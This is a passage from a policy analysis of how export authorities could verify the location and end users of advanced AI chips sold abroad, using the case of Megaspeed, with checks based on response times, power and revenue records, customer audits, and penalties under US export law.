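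A fast private line can make a distant chip appear somewhat closer under this method, so BIS would need servers near the approved sites and strict time limits. Anyone who took control of one of those servers could falsify its measurements. The larger problem in Megaspeed's case is that a chip still in its box cannot respond. An accreditation could require every chip to respond within, say, 60 days of delivery and treat a failure to do so as a reason to inspect.

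Such a check might catch the kind of diversion recently discovered in Shanghai. According to Chinese financing records, a borrower there pledged a rack of Nvidia GB300s for a $14 million loan. Another record places a GB200 server in the same building. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte says it shipped the equipment to Malaysia under an export licence (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026). The licence may have been Taiwanese, since the United States did not generally require one for Malaysia before November. None of this establishes that Megaspeed handled the rack. Bloomberg has separately reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang.

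The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would direct the Commerce Secretary to require a location-verification mechanism on exported advanced AI chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a bill in September. A legal requirement would matter because smugglers can decline to use voluntary software. But a location check would not detect a Chinese developer remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

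### Power, billing and customer records

Electricity records help establish whether chips are running. They are cheap to obtain and often come from a landlord or utility with no stake in the operator's claims. In April 2026, Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* reported that Bridge Data Centres had removed Megaspeed from a Malaysian site. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reported that Bridge gave 68.4 megawatts of Megaspeed's former capacity to another cloud company.

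That is enough power for roughly 30,000 to 50,000 chips, depending on the model. Running all 136,000 would take at least 180 megawatts. Megaspeed had other sites, so the difference doesn't show that any chips were missing. An auditor could have asked for the power contracts at every site and checked whether together they provided enough power for all the chips.

Revenue is another rough check on how many chips were in use. If Megaspeed charged $2 an hour per chip, its 2024 revenue would match the income from renting out about 17,000 chips all year. By comparison, $3 billion would buy about 88,000 chips at the average value in the customs records, about $34,000 each. Chips that arrived in December would have earned almost nothing that year, and some of the assets may not have been chips. A gap that large would still justify asking which chips were in service and when each had started.

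Neither test identifies the user. Network records show where connections come from, but a customer can route them through another country. To identify the user, an auditor has to compare contracts, payments and login accounts with the provider's customer list, and then trace each customer's parent company. Apex Enterprise Solutions would look like an ordinary Singapore company on a list that gave only names and addresses. This work is expensive and intrusive, and it fails if the provider keeps false records or a customer passes its access to someone else.

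Audits of this kind were mainly preparation for future law when Avellar and Grunewald wrote that US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. Their statement is now out of date in practice, because the November rule's licence requirement for chips gives auditors a legal limit of 12 million TPP to check against.

The new limit also changes what auditors should measure. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding up each customer's operations over six months, whereas the November rule limits the computing power provided at any one time. A Chinese developer that rented 2,000 H100s for one week would have 31.6 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit. Averaged over six months, that use is equivalent to 77 chips running continuously, or about 1.2 million TPP. Auditors therefore need each customer's highest allocation as well as its total use.

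### Proving both location and use

Some checks establish where hardware is, and others establish who benefits from it. The ratings below are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements of how hard each method would be to evade, and are not based on tests.

| Check | Where the chips are | Who uses them | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership review | No | Shows who controls a company, if records are complete | Medium |
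| Declared use against actual business | No | Shows whether the stated use is plausible | Low |
| Count on site | Yes, on the day of the visit | No | High |
| Random return of chips | Yes, for the chips requested | No | High |
| Response time | Roughly, once chips are running | No | High |
| Power records | Show how much equipment is running at a site | No | Not rated separately |
| Audit of customer use | No | Shows direct customers, if records are honest | Medium |

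All three highly rated methods check where chips are. If all of Megaspeed's chips had been in Malaysia or Indonesia, all three methods could have given it a clean result while Alibaba used the chips. Even a perfect customer audit would cover only the chips in the provider's records, so it could miss a provider that rented out half its chips honestly and sold the rest.

An accreditation for remote access therefore needs one complete inventory for both kinds of check. The inventory would have to list every delivered chip as in use by a named customer, idle, in storage or out of service, and the auditor would test a sample from each group. Megaspeed's census could be a useful start if the law firm publishes its method and lets BIS choose the samples. A count that the company commissions and controls would be weaker evidence.

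### Penalties

Under US law, an individual can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal export violation. In an administrative case, BIS can impose a fine of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An unlicensed sale of $50 million worth of servers could therefore lead to a $100 million fine. In February 2026 BIS fined the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million, the statutory maximum, for supplying a company on the Entity List.

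Unlike Applied Materials, a small company in Singapore may have no assets in the United States and no reason to pay a fine. BIS can fine a foreign company without another government's help, but Avellar and Grunewald note that a criminal case depends on indictment and extradition. Singapore has said it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it prosecutes fraud, which could include lying to a supplier about where servers are going.

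Adding such a company to the Entity List may be the most effective penalty. Megaspeed's suppliers now need a licence to send it anything covered by US export rules, including spare parts and software, and BIS will refuse by default. Listing goes further than loss of accreditation because it can gradually make the chips a company already has harder to maintain. But Megaspeed was listed about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, which left plenty of time to move or rent out the hardware. BIS could act faster against an accredited foreign provider if it required a deposit in the United States, which the provider would forfeit for submitting a false inventory or refusing an inspection.
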